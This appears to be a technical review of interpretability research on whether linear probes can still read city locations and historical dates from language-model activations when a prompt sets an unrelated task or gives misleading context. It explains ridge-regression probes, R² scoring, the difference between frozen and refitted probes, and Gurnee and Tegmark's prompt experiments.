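# Do language models keep track of place and time when the task does not need them? Probing under unrelated and adversarial prompts

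## Reading places and dates from a model's activations

Probing is a way to find out what information a neural network holds while it works. A researcher records the network's internal numbers, called activations, and fits a small statistical model that predicts some known quantity from them. Suppose a user asks a language model to count the letters in "Cairo", a task for which the city's location is irrelevant. A researcher can still try to predict Cairo's latitude, about 30 degrees north, from the activations at that word. If such predictions are accurate for many cities that were not used in the fitting, the language model holds information about place even when the task doesn't need it. Most of the evidence comes from an easier case, in which the model receives only a name and no task. The basic study of this kind is *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (Gurnee and Tegmark, 2023),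 and nearly all later work starts from its methods and scores.

### Tokens, layers and activations

The language models discussed here are transformers, neural networks that learn to predict the next token of a text from the tokens before it. A token is a common word or a fragment of a longer or rarer one. Names usually take up several tokens. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, ran Gurnee and Tegmark's place names and personal names through the tokenizer of Pythia, an open family of research models. The tokenizer split 97% of them into more than one token, with a median of three.

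The model first turns each token into a vector, an ordered list of numbers. In Llama-2, the family of open models from Meta on which most of this work rests, the list has 4,096 entries in the smallest version and 8,192 in the largest. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers (32 in the smallest version). Each layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a multilayer perceptron, or MLP, then transforms each token's vector on its own. Locatelli, Tonucci and colleagues (2026), in *Textual Supervision Enhances Geospatial Representations in Vision-Language Models*, write the two steps as follows, leaving out some rescaling:

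$$h^{(l)} = x^{(l)} + \mathrm{Attention}(x^{(l)}), \qquad x^{(l+1)} = h^{(l)} + \mathrm{MLP}(h^{(l)})$$

Here $x^{(l)}$ stands for the vectors that enter layer $l$, and $h^{(l)}$ for the same vectors after attention has added its output. Both steps add to the existing vectors, so the vector at each token is a running sum, called the residual stream, to which every layer contributes. An activation is the residual stream's vector at one token and one layer.

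The two most important tokens are the name token and the answer position. The name token is the last token of the name, the first point at which the model has processed the whole name. The answer position is the last token of the prompt, and the model uses the final activation there to compute a probability for every possible next token. In "How many letters are there in Cairo? Answer:" the two are several tokens apart. Attention in these models runs only backwards, so the activation at the name token depends only on the name and the words before it. If the prompt begins "Cairo is a word with how many letters?", the activation at "Cairo" is the same as it would be if the name stood alone, and the letter-counting task cannot affect it.

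### Fitting and scoring a probe

To build a probe, a researcher runs a long list of names through the model and saves one activation per name, all from the same layer. With $n$ names and activations of length $d$, this gives a table $A$ with $n$ rows and $d$ columns. A second table, $Y$, holds the known answers, with two columns for latitude and longitude or one for a date. Gurnee and Tegmark then fit a ridge regression:

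$$\hat{W} = \arg\min_{W} \; \lVert Y - AW \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert W \rVert_2^2 = (A^{\top}A + \lambda I)^{-1}A^{\top}Y$$

$W$ is a table of weights, one for each pairing of an activation entry with a quantity to predict. The first term adds up the squared gaps between the true answers and the predictions $AW$. The second adds up the squared weights, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily large weights are penalized. The expression on the right is the exact solution ($I$ is the identity matrix and $A^{\top}$ is $A$ with rows and columns exchanged), so fitting takes one calculation. The predictions are $\hat{Y} = A\hat{W}$. For one place, each predicted quantity is the sum of the activation's 4,096 numbers, each multiplied by its weight.

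A regression with 4,096 weights per coordinate can nearly memorize a list of several thousand places, and the penalty limits this. Gurnee and Tegmark choose $\lambda$ by leave-one-out cross-validation. For each candidate value, they measure how well a fit to all the other training names predicts the coordinates of each one, which ridge regression allows without refitting each time. The final score measures how well the probe predicts on a test set of names not used in fitting. A quantity is decodable from an activation when a probe predicts it well on such names.

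To keep information from leaking into the test set, Gurnee and Tegmark put all of a creator's works on the same side of the split, since songs by one artist tend to come from the same years. They did the same with New York buildings in one complex, such as a university or an airport. Their ordinary split leaves places from the same country on both sides, but in a separate test they held out whole countries.

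The main score is $R^2$, the share of a quantity's variance that the predictions explain:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}$$

In this formula, $y_i$ is the true value for name $i$, $\hat{y}_i$ is the prediction and $\bar{y}$ is the average of the true values. Perfect predictions score 1, and always guessing the average scores 0. Predictions worse than that guess score below 0, as *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (Modell, 2026) points out. Because the formula squares the errors, middling scores look better than they are. An $R^2$ of 0.88 leaves 12% of the variance unexplained, so the typical error is about a third of the standard deviation of the true values. With an $R^2$ of 0.22, the typical error is still 88% of the standard deviation.

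$R^2$ also depends on how widely the true values are spread. A probe on world places can score close to 0.9 with errors of hundreds of miles, while guessing the centre of New York City for every address in the city scores 0 with errors of only a few miles. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, argues that a raw probe score can't be interpreted without knowing how well simple features of the input predict the same quantity.

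Gurnee and Tegmark also report Spearman's rank correlation, which compares only the order of the predictions with the order of the true values. If a probe puts every historical figure in the right order but predicts each date at half its true distance from the average, its rank correlation is 1 and its $R^2$ is 0.75. A gap like this suggests that the activations contain the order of places or dates but that the probe converts that order poorly into degrees or years.

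### Six datasets and their scores

Gurnee and Tegmark (ICLR 2024) assembled three datasets of places and three of dates. The last two columns of the table give the $R^2$ of linear probes on test names, at a layer 60% of the way through the model.

| Dataset | Names | Examples | Quantity predicted | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World places | 39,585 | Los Angeles, Caspian Sea | latitude and longitude | 0.881 | 0.911 |
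| United States places | 29,997 | Fenway Park, Riverside County | latitude and longitude | 0.799 | 0.864 |
| New York City places | 19,838 | Borden Avenue Bridge | latitude and longitude | 0.219 | 0.359 |
| Historical figures | 37,539 | Cleopatra, Carl Sagan | year of death | 0.785 | 0.835 |
| Songs, films and books | 31,321 | Stephen King's It | release date | 0.788 | 0.885 |
| News headlines | 28,389 | a *New York Times* headline about the annual Hajj | publication date | 0.564 | 0.746 |

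Most of the names are well known. Gurnee and Tegmark dropped any world place, song, film or book whose English Wikipedia article had drawn fewer than 5,000 views over three years. For historical figures, they kept the 350 most famous people who died in each decade, according to a rough index of fame. They note that the world list leans towards English-speaking countries and has an outsized number of British railway stations. About a quarter of its entries originally ended in a state or province, as in "Dallas County, Iowa". Gurnee and Tegmark reordered these, as in "Iowa's Dallas County", so that the name token would not be the name of a state. But attention can still carry "Iowa" forward to that token, so for these entries the text contains part of the answer.

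For the main scores, Gurnee and Tegmark gave the model only the name and the marker that opens every text, then read the residual stream at the name token in every layer. They tested Llama-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and six Pythia models with 160 million to 6.9 billion. Larger models gave higher scores. Llama-2 did much better than Pythia, which they suspect is because it was trained on more text, 2 trillion tokens against 300 billion. Scores were lowest for New York City, as they had expected because most of its entries are obscure, but it also had the largest proportional improvement with the largest model.

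Barenholtz repeated the analysis for two of the datasets on Llama-2-7B and got scores of 0.87 for world places and 0.78 for year of death, within 0.01 of the published figures. On a subset of the places, where the scores were slightly higher, half of the predictions fell within about 760 kilometres of the true location. That is close enough to place Cairo in the eastern Mediterranean, but not to reliably place it in Egypt. For year of death, the median error was 95 years over a range of nearly 2,800 years.

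In nearly all the models and datasets, the probe scores climb smoothly through the first half of the layers and then level off. Barenholtz reports that in Llama-2-7B, the probe scored 0.49 for latitude and 0.56 for longitude before the first layer, where the activation is only the stored vector for the name's last token. At layer 24 it scored 0.88 for both. The score for year of death rose from 0.31 to 0.78. Modell found the same rise and plateau in Llama-2-7B with a more flexible probe, which searches for any smooth function of a date or location that the activations predict linearly. The pattern agrees with earlier research on factual recall, which Gurnee and Tegmark cite as a guide. That research found that MLPs in the early and middle layers typically write facts about a subject into the residual stream at the subject's last token.

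A linear probe can only compute weighted sums of the activations, so Gurnee and Tegmark also trained nonlinear probes, with a middle layer of 256 artificial neurons, to check whether the linear ones missed anything. Any gains were small, and some scores fell. The score for world places rose from 0.881 to 0.897 in the 7B model and from 0.911 to 0.926 in the 70B model. The score for New York City fell from 0.359 to 0.312 in the 70B model, and the score for headlines fell from 0.564 to 0.467 in the 7B model. Gurnee and Tegmark call this strong evidence that the models represent space and time linearly, or "at the very least" that the quantities are linearly decodable.

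A good linear fit shows that latitude can be read from the activations, but not whether it is a prominent direction in them or a faint one that the regression picked out. In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) simulated a network that received two hidden coordinates in scrambled form. Even when the network's weights were random and untrained, a linear probe recovered both coordinates almost perfectly once the network was about 100 units wide, although most of the variation in its activations was not linearly related to them. Their other experiments concern vision models, and a place name contains far less information about latitude than the scrambled input contained about its coordinates, so the result does not cast doubt on Llama-2 having learned geography from its training text.

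Llama-2 and Pythia date from 2023. Much more capable models have since replaced them, but there are few comparable measurements on newer models. jacob_drori (2024), in *There is a globe in your LLM*, a short LessWrong post, used the world places with Llama-3-8B-Instruct and trained the probe to predict positions on a three-dimensional globe. The average error on test places was 535 miles in a straight line through the Earth. This makes the model look slightly better than it is, because the author had first removed about 7,000 places whose country the model named wrongly. Chu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models*, probed recent open models, including Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-4-12B, but only after further training on descriptions of locations in Los Angeles and London, so their results do not update the table.

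### Why the prompt matters

All the scores in the table come from names given without a task. In the letter-counting prompt, attention can add information from the preceding words to the activation at "Cairo", which changes the input to every later layer. Those layers might add the same geographic information as before, or less of it, or they might add so much about spelling that a probe fitted to bare names no longer gives sensible coordinates. A score of 0.881 on bare names is compatible with any of these outcomes. Gurnee and Tegmark tried putting a few short texts in front of the names, but none gave the model an unrelated task.

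Experiments with images suggest that the prompt can affect how well probes recover location. Locatelli and colleagues showed photographs to models that accept both pictures and text, and fitted probes for latitude and longitude at the last token of the input. Without a text prompt, the scores for Google's Gemma 3 fell through the later layers, in extreme cases below zero. When the prompt asked for the coordinates, the decline was much milder, and the scores for Alibaba's Qwen2.5 rose sharply, to as much as 0.88 on photographs of landmarks. Locatelli and colleagues suggest that a model gives geographic information less weight when no text asks for it. However, they compared a request for the location with no request at all, and they probed the end of the input, where the model is about to produce its answer. The results could be quite different for a name token in the middle of a letter-counting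 prompt.

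## What makes a prompt unrelated or adversarial, and what it means to persist

A researcher can put several kinds of text around a place name, including a letter-counting question. The table below sorts them into six kinds, with Cairo as the example in each. This is a working arrangement, not a standard scheme. Gurnee and Tegmark tested three of these kinds: no prompt, a request for the fact, and random tokens. In the other three, the text points away from the city's real location.

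| Kind of prompt | Example | Part that the location plays |
|---|---|---|
| No prompt | Cairo | There is no task |
| Request for the coordinates | What is the latitude and longitude of Cairo | It is the answer |
| Unrelated task | Count the letters in the word Cairo | The answer does not depend on it |
| Random tokens | blue ing 47 sofa ; under rit maple kg so Cairo | There is no task, and the text before the name is noise |
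| Contradicting context | Cairo is a port in northern Norway. The mayor of Cairo | The text gives a false location |
| Instruction to ignore the topic | Do not think about where places are. Cairo | The text asks the model to leave it out |

An unrelated prompt sets a task that the model can complete without the city's location. An adversarial prompt is meant to interfere with the model's representation of that location by adding random tokens, giving a false context that contradicts the true location, or telling the model to ignore geography. None of the prompts in the table is adversarial in the stricter sense used in much of machine learning, where a search procedure tunes inputs to cause errors.

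Gurnee and Tegmark found that probe scores dropped after ten random tokens, but random tokens contain no task, so this result does not show how a letter-counting task would affect the scores. A prompt that says Cairo is a port in northern Norway leaves two candidate latitudes, Cairo's real one at about 30 degrees north and the port's at about 70. Researchers can test a probe against either, so a claim that "the latitude persists" is ambiguous unless they say which one they mean.

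### Borderline tasks

One way to check whether a task is unrelated to a city's location is to imagine moving the city while keeping its name. If the correct answer stays the same, the task does not need the location. Counting the letters in "Cairo" would still give five, but the right advice on what to pack for Cairo in January could change.

Translation is harder to classify. To translate "Cairo" into French, a model doesn't need the city's latitude, but it does need to know which Cairo the text means. The Egyptian capital is "Le Caire" in French, while the town in Illinois stays "Cairo". The model may use the city's country or region to tell them apart, so decodable latitude in a translation prompt could be a by-product of identifying the city.

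Questions about countries are even closer to geography. "Cairo is the capital of which country?" can be answered without coordinates, but a probe can predict latitude fairly well from the country alone by placing every city at its country's centre. Even letter-counting prompts carry some information about place, because a name's spelling hints at its region, so a persistence score needs a baseline for comparison.

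Whether a prompt is unrelated also depends on the quantity that the probe predicts. Completing "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for" requires the year in the prompt but not Ronaldo's year of birth, so the prompt is related for a probe of the stated year and close to unrelated for a probe of his birth year.

Tasks can be more or less related to geography, so a good experiment would use several that vary in how closely they relate to it. Letter counting and alphabetical sorting have little to do with geography, translation has more, and a question about the country has the most. If latitude were decodable only for the more closely related tasks, the model would probably be computing it as needed.

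### Why word order matters

Each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so a task placed after a name does not change the activation at the name. A probe that scores 0.881 on bare names will therefore also score 0.881 at the name token in prompts such as "Cairo. How many letters does that word have?" The architecture guarantees this result, so it is not evidence that the model keeps track of place during unrelated tasks.

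The same is true when a prompt repeats the name. In "Cairo is a port in northern Norway. The mayor of Cairo", the false location comes after the first "Cairo", so it can affect only the second.

An informative test either puts the task before the city's name or reads the activation at a later token. With the task first, reading the activation at the name token shows whether the model works out the city's location when it has already received a task that does not need it. Reading at a later token, such as the answer position, shows whether attention has carried the location forward. Failing to find the location at the answer position would not be surprising, since the model is about to produce the number five and does not need latitude to do so. The location could still be available at the name token, which every later token can read from.

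Gurnee and Tegmark argue that training favors activations at the name token that suit any question that might follow, which is a reason to expect persistence there. The argument is strongest when the task comes after the name. An instruction that comes first narrows down what is likely to follow, but the next sentence could still be a question about where Cairo is.

There is good evidence that earlier text can change the activation at a name. In *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall*, Niwa, Kaneko and Inui (2026) gave four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters incomplete sentences whose correct ending depends on the year, such as the one about Ronaldo. Stopping the name's tokens from attending to the year lowered the probability of the correct answer, mainly through a loss in the early and middle layers. Stopping the final token from attending to the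 year also lowered the probability, but this effect began in the middle layers. Information about the year therefore reached the answer both through the name and directly.

Niwa and colleagues then copied the activation at the last token of the name from a prompt with one year into an otherwise identical prompt with another year. This raised the model's score for the first year's correct answer and lowered its score for the second year's. A general "year" component, estimated from other names, reproduced at most about a quarter of the effect. Most of the effect was specific to the person or thing in the question.

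In this experiment the answer depends on the year, and Niwa and colleagues measured changes in the answer, not whether a stored date could be decoded. An irrelevant instruction might change the name token much less. Niwa and colleagues did not test prompts with the year after the name, because in English that order changes the construction or produces an unusual sentence, and either could affect the model. Tests of persistence have the same problem if they compare "Count the letters in Cairo" with "Cairo: count the letters". A cleaner test keeps the name at the end and changes only the task, as in "Give the latitude of the city Cairo" and "Give the length of the word Cairo".

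A probe's result can depend on which token it reads. *Represented but misread* (2026) examines information about the authorship of a text before and after post-training, the further training that a base model receives. Probes trained on the base model worked about as well on the post-trained model when they read tokens within the text. At the last position, where the model forms its answer, they transferred only partially, and in one case hardly at all. Probes trained and tested on the same version of the model could still decode the information there, although in four of six model families they did worse on at least one collection of texts after post-training. The study varied the model's training rather than the prompt, but a prompt could produce the same difference between tokens.

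### Refitted and frozen probes

Persistence can mean that the location is still present in the activations, or that it is present in the same form as before. Let $A_0$ be the table of activations for bare names and $A_1$ the table for the same names after a letter-counting instruction. A researcher fits probe weights $W_0$ to $A_0$ and $W_1$ to $A_1$. The predictions $A_1W_1$ come from a refitted probe, trained on the new prompt, and $A_1W_0$ from a frozen probe, trained only on bare names.

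A high score for the refitted probe shows that the location is still linearly decodable, and a high score for the frozen probe also shows that the old weights still work. In both cases, the probe must not have been trained on the test names under any prompt. If Cairo is in the training set as a bare name and in the test set with the instruction, the two activations may be so similar that a memorized answer looks like successful transfer.

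Consider five people who died in 1800, 1850, 1900, 1950 and 2000. A frozen probe reads each date 100 years late, so it gives 1900 for the first person and 2100 for the last. The order is perfect. But each squared error is 10,000, which adds up to 50,000, while the squared distances of the true years from their average of 1900 add up to 25,000. The score is

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{50{,}000}{25{,}000} = -1$$

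which is worse than guessing 1900 for everyone. A refitted probe only has to subtract 100 from its constant term, and its score returns to 1. If the readings are 20 years late, the squared errors add up to 2,000 and the frozen probe still scores 0.92.

Other simple distortions follow the same pattern. Suppose the frozen probe stretches the true distances from the average by a factor $s$ and then adds a constant error $c$. If $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the true values, the score is

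$$R^2 = 1 - (1-s)^2 - \frac{c^2}{\sigma^2}$$

The table applies this to the five dates, for which $\sigma^2$ is 5,000.

| Readings of the frozen probe | Rank correlation | Frozen $R^2$ | Refitted $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 20 years late | 1 | 0.92 | 1 |
| 100 years late | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Half the true distance from 1900 | 1 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Mirrored around 1900 | −1 | −3 | 1 |
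| Always 1900 | undefined | 0 | anything from 0 to 1 |

How much a shift lowers the score depends on the spread of the dates. For these five people, an error of about 71 years lowers the score to 0. In a list of dates with a standard deviation of 500 years, the full 100-year error would lower it by only 0.04. In the last row of the table, the old weights no longer recover any information about dates. The refitted score depends on whether the dates have moved to a different direction in the activations or have disappeared.

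Gurnee and Tegmark found a real counterpart to the late dates, although they changed the type of name and not the prompt. They trained probes on songs, films and books with one type left out, then tested them on that type. They measured the error for each work as the share of other works whose predicted dates were closer to its true date than its own prediction was, with chance at 0.5. In Llama-2-70B, this error was 0.159 when the training set included all types and 0.271 for a type left out. The rank correlation stayed high, so they suspect that the probe's constant term generalizes poorly, since the types are not spread evenly over the years. Similarly, the probes placed countries left out of the training set in the correct relative position but not the correct absolute one.

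When the frozen and refitted probes both do well under a new prompt, the information is present in a form that the old weights can still decode. When both do badly, a linear probe can't find the information at that token and layer, but it may exist at another token or in a nonlinear form. When only the frozen probe does well, the refitted probe usually had too few training examples.

The most ambiguous result is a low score for the frozen probe and a high score for the refitted one. The model may have changed how it encodes latitude, or the original probe may have relied on something correlated with latitude. For example, activations for bare names might contain both the latitude and the language that a name seems to come from. Ridge regression tends to spread its weights over both because both help predict latitude. If a spelling task then changes the activations that reflect language, the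 frozen probe's predictions become less accurate even though the encoding of latitude has not changed. Rank correlation helps identify a simple shift, and a probe trained on several prompts together is less likely to depend on a feature that only one of them produces.

### Evidence from transfers between prompts

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, make the same distinction between the presence of information and its form. They had Qwen3-4B-Instruct decide whether the sum of four numbers was even and write several lines before giving its verdict. At each token before the verdict, they computed how strongly the model favoured "yes" over "no", and fitted ridge probes to predict this preference from the activations. Probes fitted separately to three versions of the prompt did very well, with correlations between predicted and actual values of 0.955 for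 the original, 0.950 for one with different wording and line labels, and 0.929 for one with "affirmative" and "negative" as the answers. A single probe trained on all three versions also performed well. But when they left one version out of the training and tested the probe on it, performance fell, especially for the changed wording.

They conclude that the same information is present under each prompt, but in coordinates that depend on the prompt. This is the clearest published support for reporting frozen and refitted scores separately. However, a single probe trained on all three versions works on all of them, so the result is also consistent with a stable direction that the probe could not identify when trained only on the other versions.

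An adversarial prompt can reverse a frozen probe's readings. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on Gemma 3 27B to separate factual from non-factual answers to yes-or-no questions asked with no earlier conversation. They then told the model that it was "opposite day" and added two examples of reversed answers. The frozen probe now tended to rate the false answers as factual and the true ones as non-factual. As with the mirrored dates in the table, the scores look like a complete failure, but the two kinds of answer remain distinguishable.

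The probe may have tracked which answer the model was supposed to give rather than which was true. Lampinen and colleagues therefore trained a second probe on examples with and without the opposite-day prompt. During longer role-play conversations, its readings stayed roughly stable for general questions but still flipped for questions about the conversation's topic, such as the model's own consciousness. This is a reason to test contradicting contexts that mention the probed place separately from those about other places. The result may not carry over to place, however, because the probe read the "yes" or "no" token after each question, and the model's representation of truth may be more sensitive to role play than its representation of a city's latitude.

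Frozen probes sometimes transfer well. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) tests models whose answers depend on whether the prompt mentions Alice or Bob. Probes trained on Alice's prompts to predict her answers still predicted them on Bob's prompts, even though the model's output no longer matched them. In *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories* (2026), probes trained to recognize the steps of mathematical solutions written in a fixed format also worked on free-form solutions, including those with no step labels.

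Larger changes of task have produced worse results. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) reports that probes for whether an answer is correct work best on the task they were trained on. Their accuracy drops substantially on a new task, even when they are trained on all the others, and the probe directions for different tasks are nearly at right angles. This result may not apply to location, because correctness may be a different quantity in arithmetic than in factual recall, while Cairo's latitude is the same in every task. Closer to geography, *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (2026) finds that the features models use for spatial reasoning overlap little between tasks and do not persist.

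Probes for latitude also face a stricter test than probes for yes-or-no properties. If the direction that encodes a quantity turns by 80 degrees and nothing else changes, a frozen probe recovers only about 17% of each value's distance from the average. It can still separate high values from low ones, but its $R^2$ falls to about 0.32. This helps explain how probes that detect unsafe requests can transfer despite a change of direction, as *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports. That study applies a probe unchanged to a later version of a model and compares it with a probe trained on that version, which serves as the ceiling. The same comparison would suit an experiment that changes the prompt.

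### What a refitted probe can hide

A refitted probe learns new weights for each prompt, but the model's own weights stay the same. If a later layer reads latitude along one direction and a prompt moves latitude to another, that layer can no longer read it, but the refitted probe will still score well. A frozen probe is more like that layer because its weights are also fixed, although other parts of the model may be able to read latitude along the new direction. Neither probe shows whether any part of the model uses latitude.

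Gurnee and Tegmark made a new set of activations for each prompt, which suggests that they also refitted their probes for each one. If so, their scores show how much of the location remained decodable, but not whether the model encoded it differently. Bai, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Concept Incongruence*, found that when a model played a character, errors in dates grew but the order of the dates stayed nearly the same. They suggest that the role adds an offset. However, they also trained probes under role play, and those probes would have corrected for any constant offset.

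Contexts that contradict the true locations create the most serious problem. For example, a set of stories might move every city to the opposite side of the equator, putting Cairo at 30 degrees south and Oslo at 60. If the activations encoded only these false latitudes, a probe refitted to the true ones would still score perfectly by reversing the sign, and the researcher would wrongly conclude that the true locations had persisted. To avoid this, the researcher can assign the false locations at random, so that the true latitude does not predict the false one, and fit one probe to the true latitudes and another to the false ones.

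## Experiments that change the text before a name

As Gurnee and Tegmark argue, training favors name tokens that suit any later question, which is a reason to expect that location survives in a letter-counting prompt. The argument rests on the quantity that training lowers, the total error in predicting each next token:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{t} \log p(x_{t+1} \mid x_1, \dots, x_t)$$

Here $x_t$ is the token at position $t$, and $p$ is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. If a name ends at position $k$, the activation there affects the prediction of the next token and, through attention, of every token after that. A text that mentions Cairo may go on to discuss the Nile, the summer heat or the flight time from London. The text up to position $k$ doesn't determine which of these will follow, so weights that put many facts about Cairo into the activation at $k$ lower the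 error on average.

An instruction before a name changes how likely each continuation is. Suppose the location helps predict later tokens in 5% of texts that mention Cairo, but in only 1% of those where a request to count letters comes first. Preparing the location is then a fifth as useful, but still somewhat useful. Leaving it out would save no computation, since the model runs every layer at every token regardless. However, an activation can hold only so much information, and unneeded facts may interfere with the ones the task requires. If that interference is large enough, training could lead the model to suppress the location after such an instruction.

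The argument is weaker for chat models. They are further trained largely on instructions followed by relevant answers, so the text after "count the letters" is much more predictable. Gurnee and Tegmark used only base versions of Llama-2, which have not had this training.

### How a model recalls a fact

The best-known account of factual recall leads to a more specific prediction. In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023), Geva, Bastings and colleagues studied GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters, 48 layers) and GPT-J (6 billion parameters, 28 layers). They gave each model incomplete sentences such as "Beats Music is owned by" and kept about 1,200 per model for which it predicted the correct next token, in this case "Apple". Each sentence has a subject (Beats Music) and a relation (being owned by).

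In their account, the early layers first add many facts about the subject to its last token (the name token). Information about the relation then moves to the answer position. Finally, attention there uses the relation to pick out the requested fact from the name token.

Geva and colleagues examined what the name token contains by taking its activation at each layer and applying the step that normally turns the final activation into next-token predictions, which ranks the whole vocabulary. In GPT-2, the top tokens for "Sukarno", Indonesia's first president, included "Indonesia" and "Jakarta", along with "Thailand" and "Bangkok". For "Roman Republic" they included "Rome", "Augustus" and "AD". The activations therefore contained rough information about place and period, along with many other associations.

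They then measured what share of the top 50 tokens also appear in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, leaving out common words. At the name token, this share rose through the layers to nearly 50%. It was much lower in the middle and upper layers at the subject's first token, the token after the subject and the answer position. Averaging the stored vectors of the subject's tokens, before any layer had processed them, gave only 4.1% in GPT-2 and 11.5% in GPT-J.

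Next, they set the MLP outputs at the name token to zero for ten consecutive early layers in GPT-2, which reduced the share by about 88% on average. Doing the same to the attention outputs reduced it by less than 30%, so the early MLPs supply most of the added facts.

To trace the later steps, Geva and colleagues stopped the answer position from attending to chosen tokens over a few neighboring layers. Blocking the subject's tokens in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the correct answer by up to 60%. Blocking the other tokens lowered it by 35% to 45%. This effect peaked in earlier layers, so they concluded that the relation reaches the answer position before the fact does.

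For 68.2% of the queries in GPT-2, at least one layer's attention output at the answer position had the model's eventual answer as its top token. This fell to 30.2% when the answer position could not attend to the subject. At the name token, the same answer ranked about 1,000th on average in a vocabulary of about 50,000. Attention therefore raises one fact far above the many others associated with the subject.

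This selection depends partly on the earlier enrichment. When Geva and colleagues replaced the subject's activations with versions from early layers, the rate at which attention extracted the answer fell by up to half. In 30.2% of the extractions in GPT-2 and 39.3% in GPT-J, they also found an attention head (one of the parallel units that make up an attention layer) whose weights alone link the subject's tokens to the answer. In those cases, some of the information could have come from the head rather than the name token.

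### What this predicts for an unrelated task

If the account also holds for a letter-counting prompt, a probe should still be able to decode location at the name token, because the MLPs that add it respond mainly to the name. At the answer position, how well a probe can decode location should depend on the task. Attention there would retrieve latitude when the task is to give the latitude, and spelling information when the task is to count letters. Attention may not be perfectly selective, so a probe might still find some latitude information during letter counting, but its score should be lower.

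The prediction for the name token extends Geva and colleagues' findings to a case they did not test. All their queries ask for a fact about the subject. In sentences like "Beats Music is owned by", the relation comes after the name, so it can't affect the name token. They checked other word orders and found that the relation still reached the answer position first, but this is little evidence of how much an earlier instruction changes the enrichment.

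Text before a name can reach the name token only through attention. Removing the attention outputs eliminated less than 30% of the associated words, but an instruction could do more damage by replacing those outputs with misleading ones. The MLPs receive whatever attention has added, so an instruction about spelling could steer them towards spelling. Niwa and colleagues found evidence of this kind of influence when a year placed before a name changed what the name token contributed to the answer.

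The measurements also concern words, whereas latitude is a continuous quantity that need not correspond to any token. Geva and colleagues note that translating activations into vocabulary rankings only approximates their contents, especially in early layers.

More recent evidence suggests that the mechanism differs between model families. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) intervenes on attention and MLPs in several architectures. It confirms that early MLPs play a key role in GPT-based models but finds that factual associations are concentrated more in attention in Qwen-based models. This could make persistence at the name token less certain. Attention at the name token draws on the preceding text, so an instruction might have more influence over which facts it adds. Or attention at later tokens might supply more of the facts, leaving fewer of them at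 the name. Either possibility would matter for current research, much of which uses Qwen models.

### Gurnee and Tegmark's prompt experiment

Gurnee and Tegmark directly tested how the text before a name affects stored places and dates, asking whether it can "induce or suppress the recall of these facts". For each condition, they collected new activations from the three Llama-2 models. The table compares each change with the bare name, using Cairo as the example place. The effects are the ones they reported, described in words because they plotted the scores without giving the differences as numbers.

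| Change | Example | Effect on $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Request for the fact | What is the latitude and longitude of Cairo | Little or none |
| Request with a hint, for United States and New York places | A question about where in the US City Hall is | Little or none |
| Ten random tokens, drawn afresh for each name | blue ing 47 sofa ; under rit maple kg so Cairo | A drop that surprised them |
| Name in capitals, for some datasets | CAIRO | A smaller drop |
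| Full stop added to a headline, with the probe reading the full stop | Pilgrims, Fewer and Socially Distanced, Arrive in Mecca for Annual Hajj. | A notable improvement |

The result for requests may mean that the model already recalls the location as well as it can from a bare name, so asking for it adds nothing. It may instead mean that coherent text before a name has little influence on what the model recalls at the name. An unrelated task could still suppress the location if the first explanation is right, but would probably do little harm if the second is.

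For well-known world places, bare names already score 0.911 in the largest model, so adding a request can't improve the score much. The New York City places are more informative because they score only 0.359 and many of their names, such as City Hall, are ambiguous without the city. A hint that the place is in New York should help the model identify it, yet the scores barely changed. Many of these places may be too obscure for the model to have learned where they are. The result would also be expected if the preceding text had little influence on the name token.

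Putting the name in all caps is a different test because it changes the name and leaves the preceding text alone. A tokenizer usually splits "CAIRO" differently from "Cairo", and the model has seen the all-caps form less often. Gurnee and Tegmark suspect that capitals interfere with detokenization, in which early layers combine the fragments of a word or name into a representation of the whole. They found the drop from capitals less surprising than the drop from random tokens.

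Only the full-stop condition tests whether the model carries information forward to a later token. A full stop has no date of its own, so any date that a probe finds there must come from the headline through attention. Gurnee and Tegmark suggest that full stops hold a summary of the sentence they end. The prompt didn't require the date, which shows that attention sometimes moves information before a question makes it necessary. This doesn't contradict the prediction for the answer position of a letter-counting prompt. A general summary is useful at the end of a headline because almost anything could follow, whereas a prompt that ends in "Answer:" requires one particular number.

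A headline also describes an event over many words. The last word of the example, "Hajj", names a yearly pilgrimage, so the model needs the reference to social distancing to place the event in 2020. A full stop might improve the reading of headlines because it gives the model one more token at which to combine these clues. The same gain might not appear for "Cairo", because the whole name is already available to the model at the name token.

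Gurnee and Tegmark call the representations "robust to prompting variations" in their abstract, but "fairly robust" in the introduction and discussion. The weaker wording fits the results better. The representations were robust to coherent text that asked about the place or date or helped to identify it, but much less robust to random tokens. No condition combined coherent text with an unrelated task. The stronger wording still appears in later work. For example, Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings*, summarize the earlier findings as showing that the representations are robust to prompt variations.

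Gurnee and Tegmark don't state whether they refitted the probes for each prompt, but their method section suggests that they did. It describes running every name through the model, "potentially prepended with a short prompt", to produce a table of activations, and then fitting a regression to a given table. The nearly unchanged scores for requests also fit this reading. A question before every name would probably shift the activations somewhat, so such scores would be more surprising from a probe that was not refitted.

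### Why random tokens lower the scores

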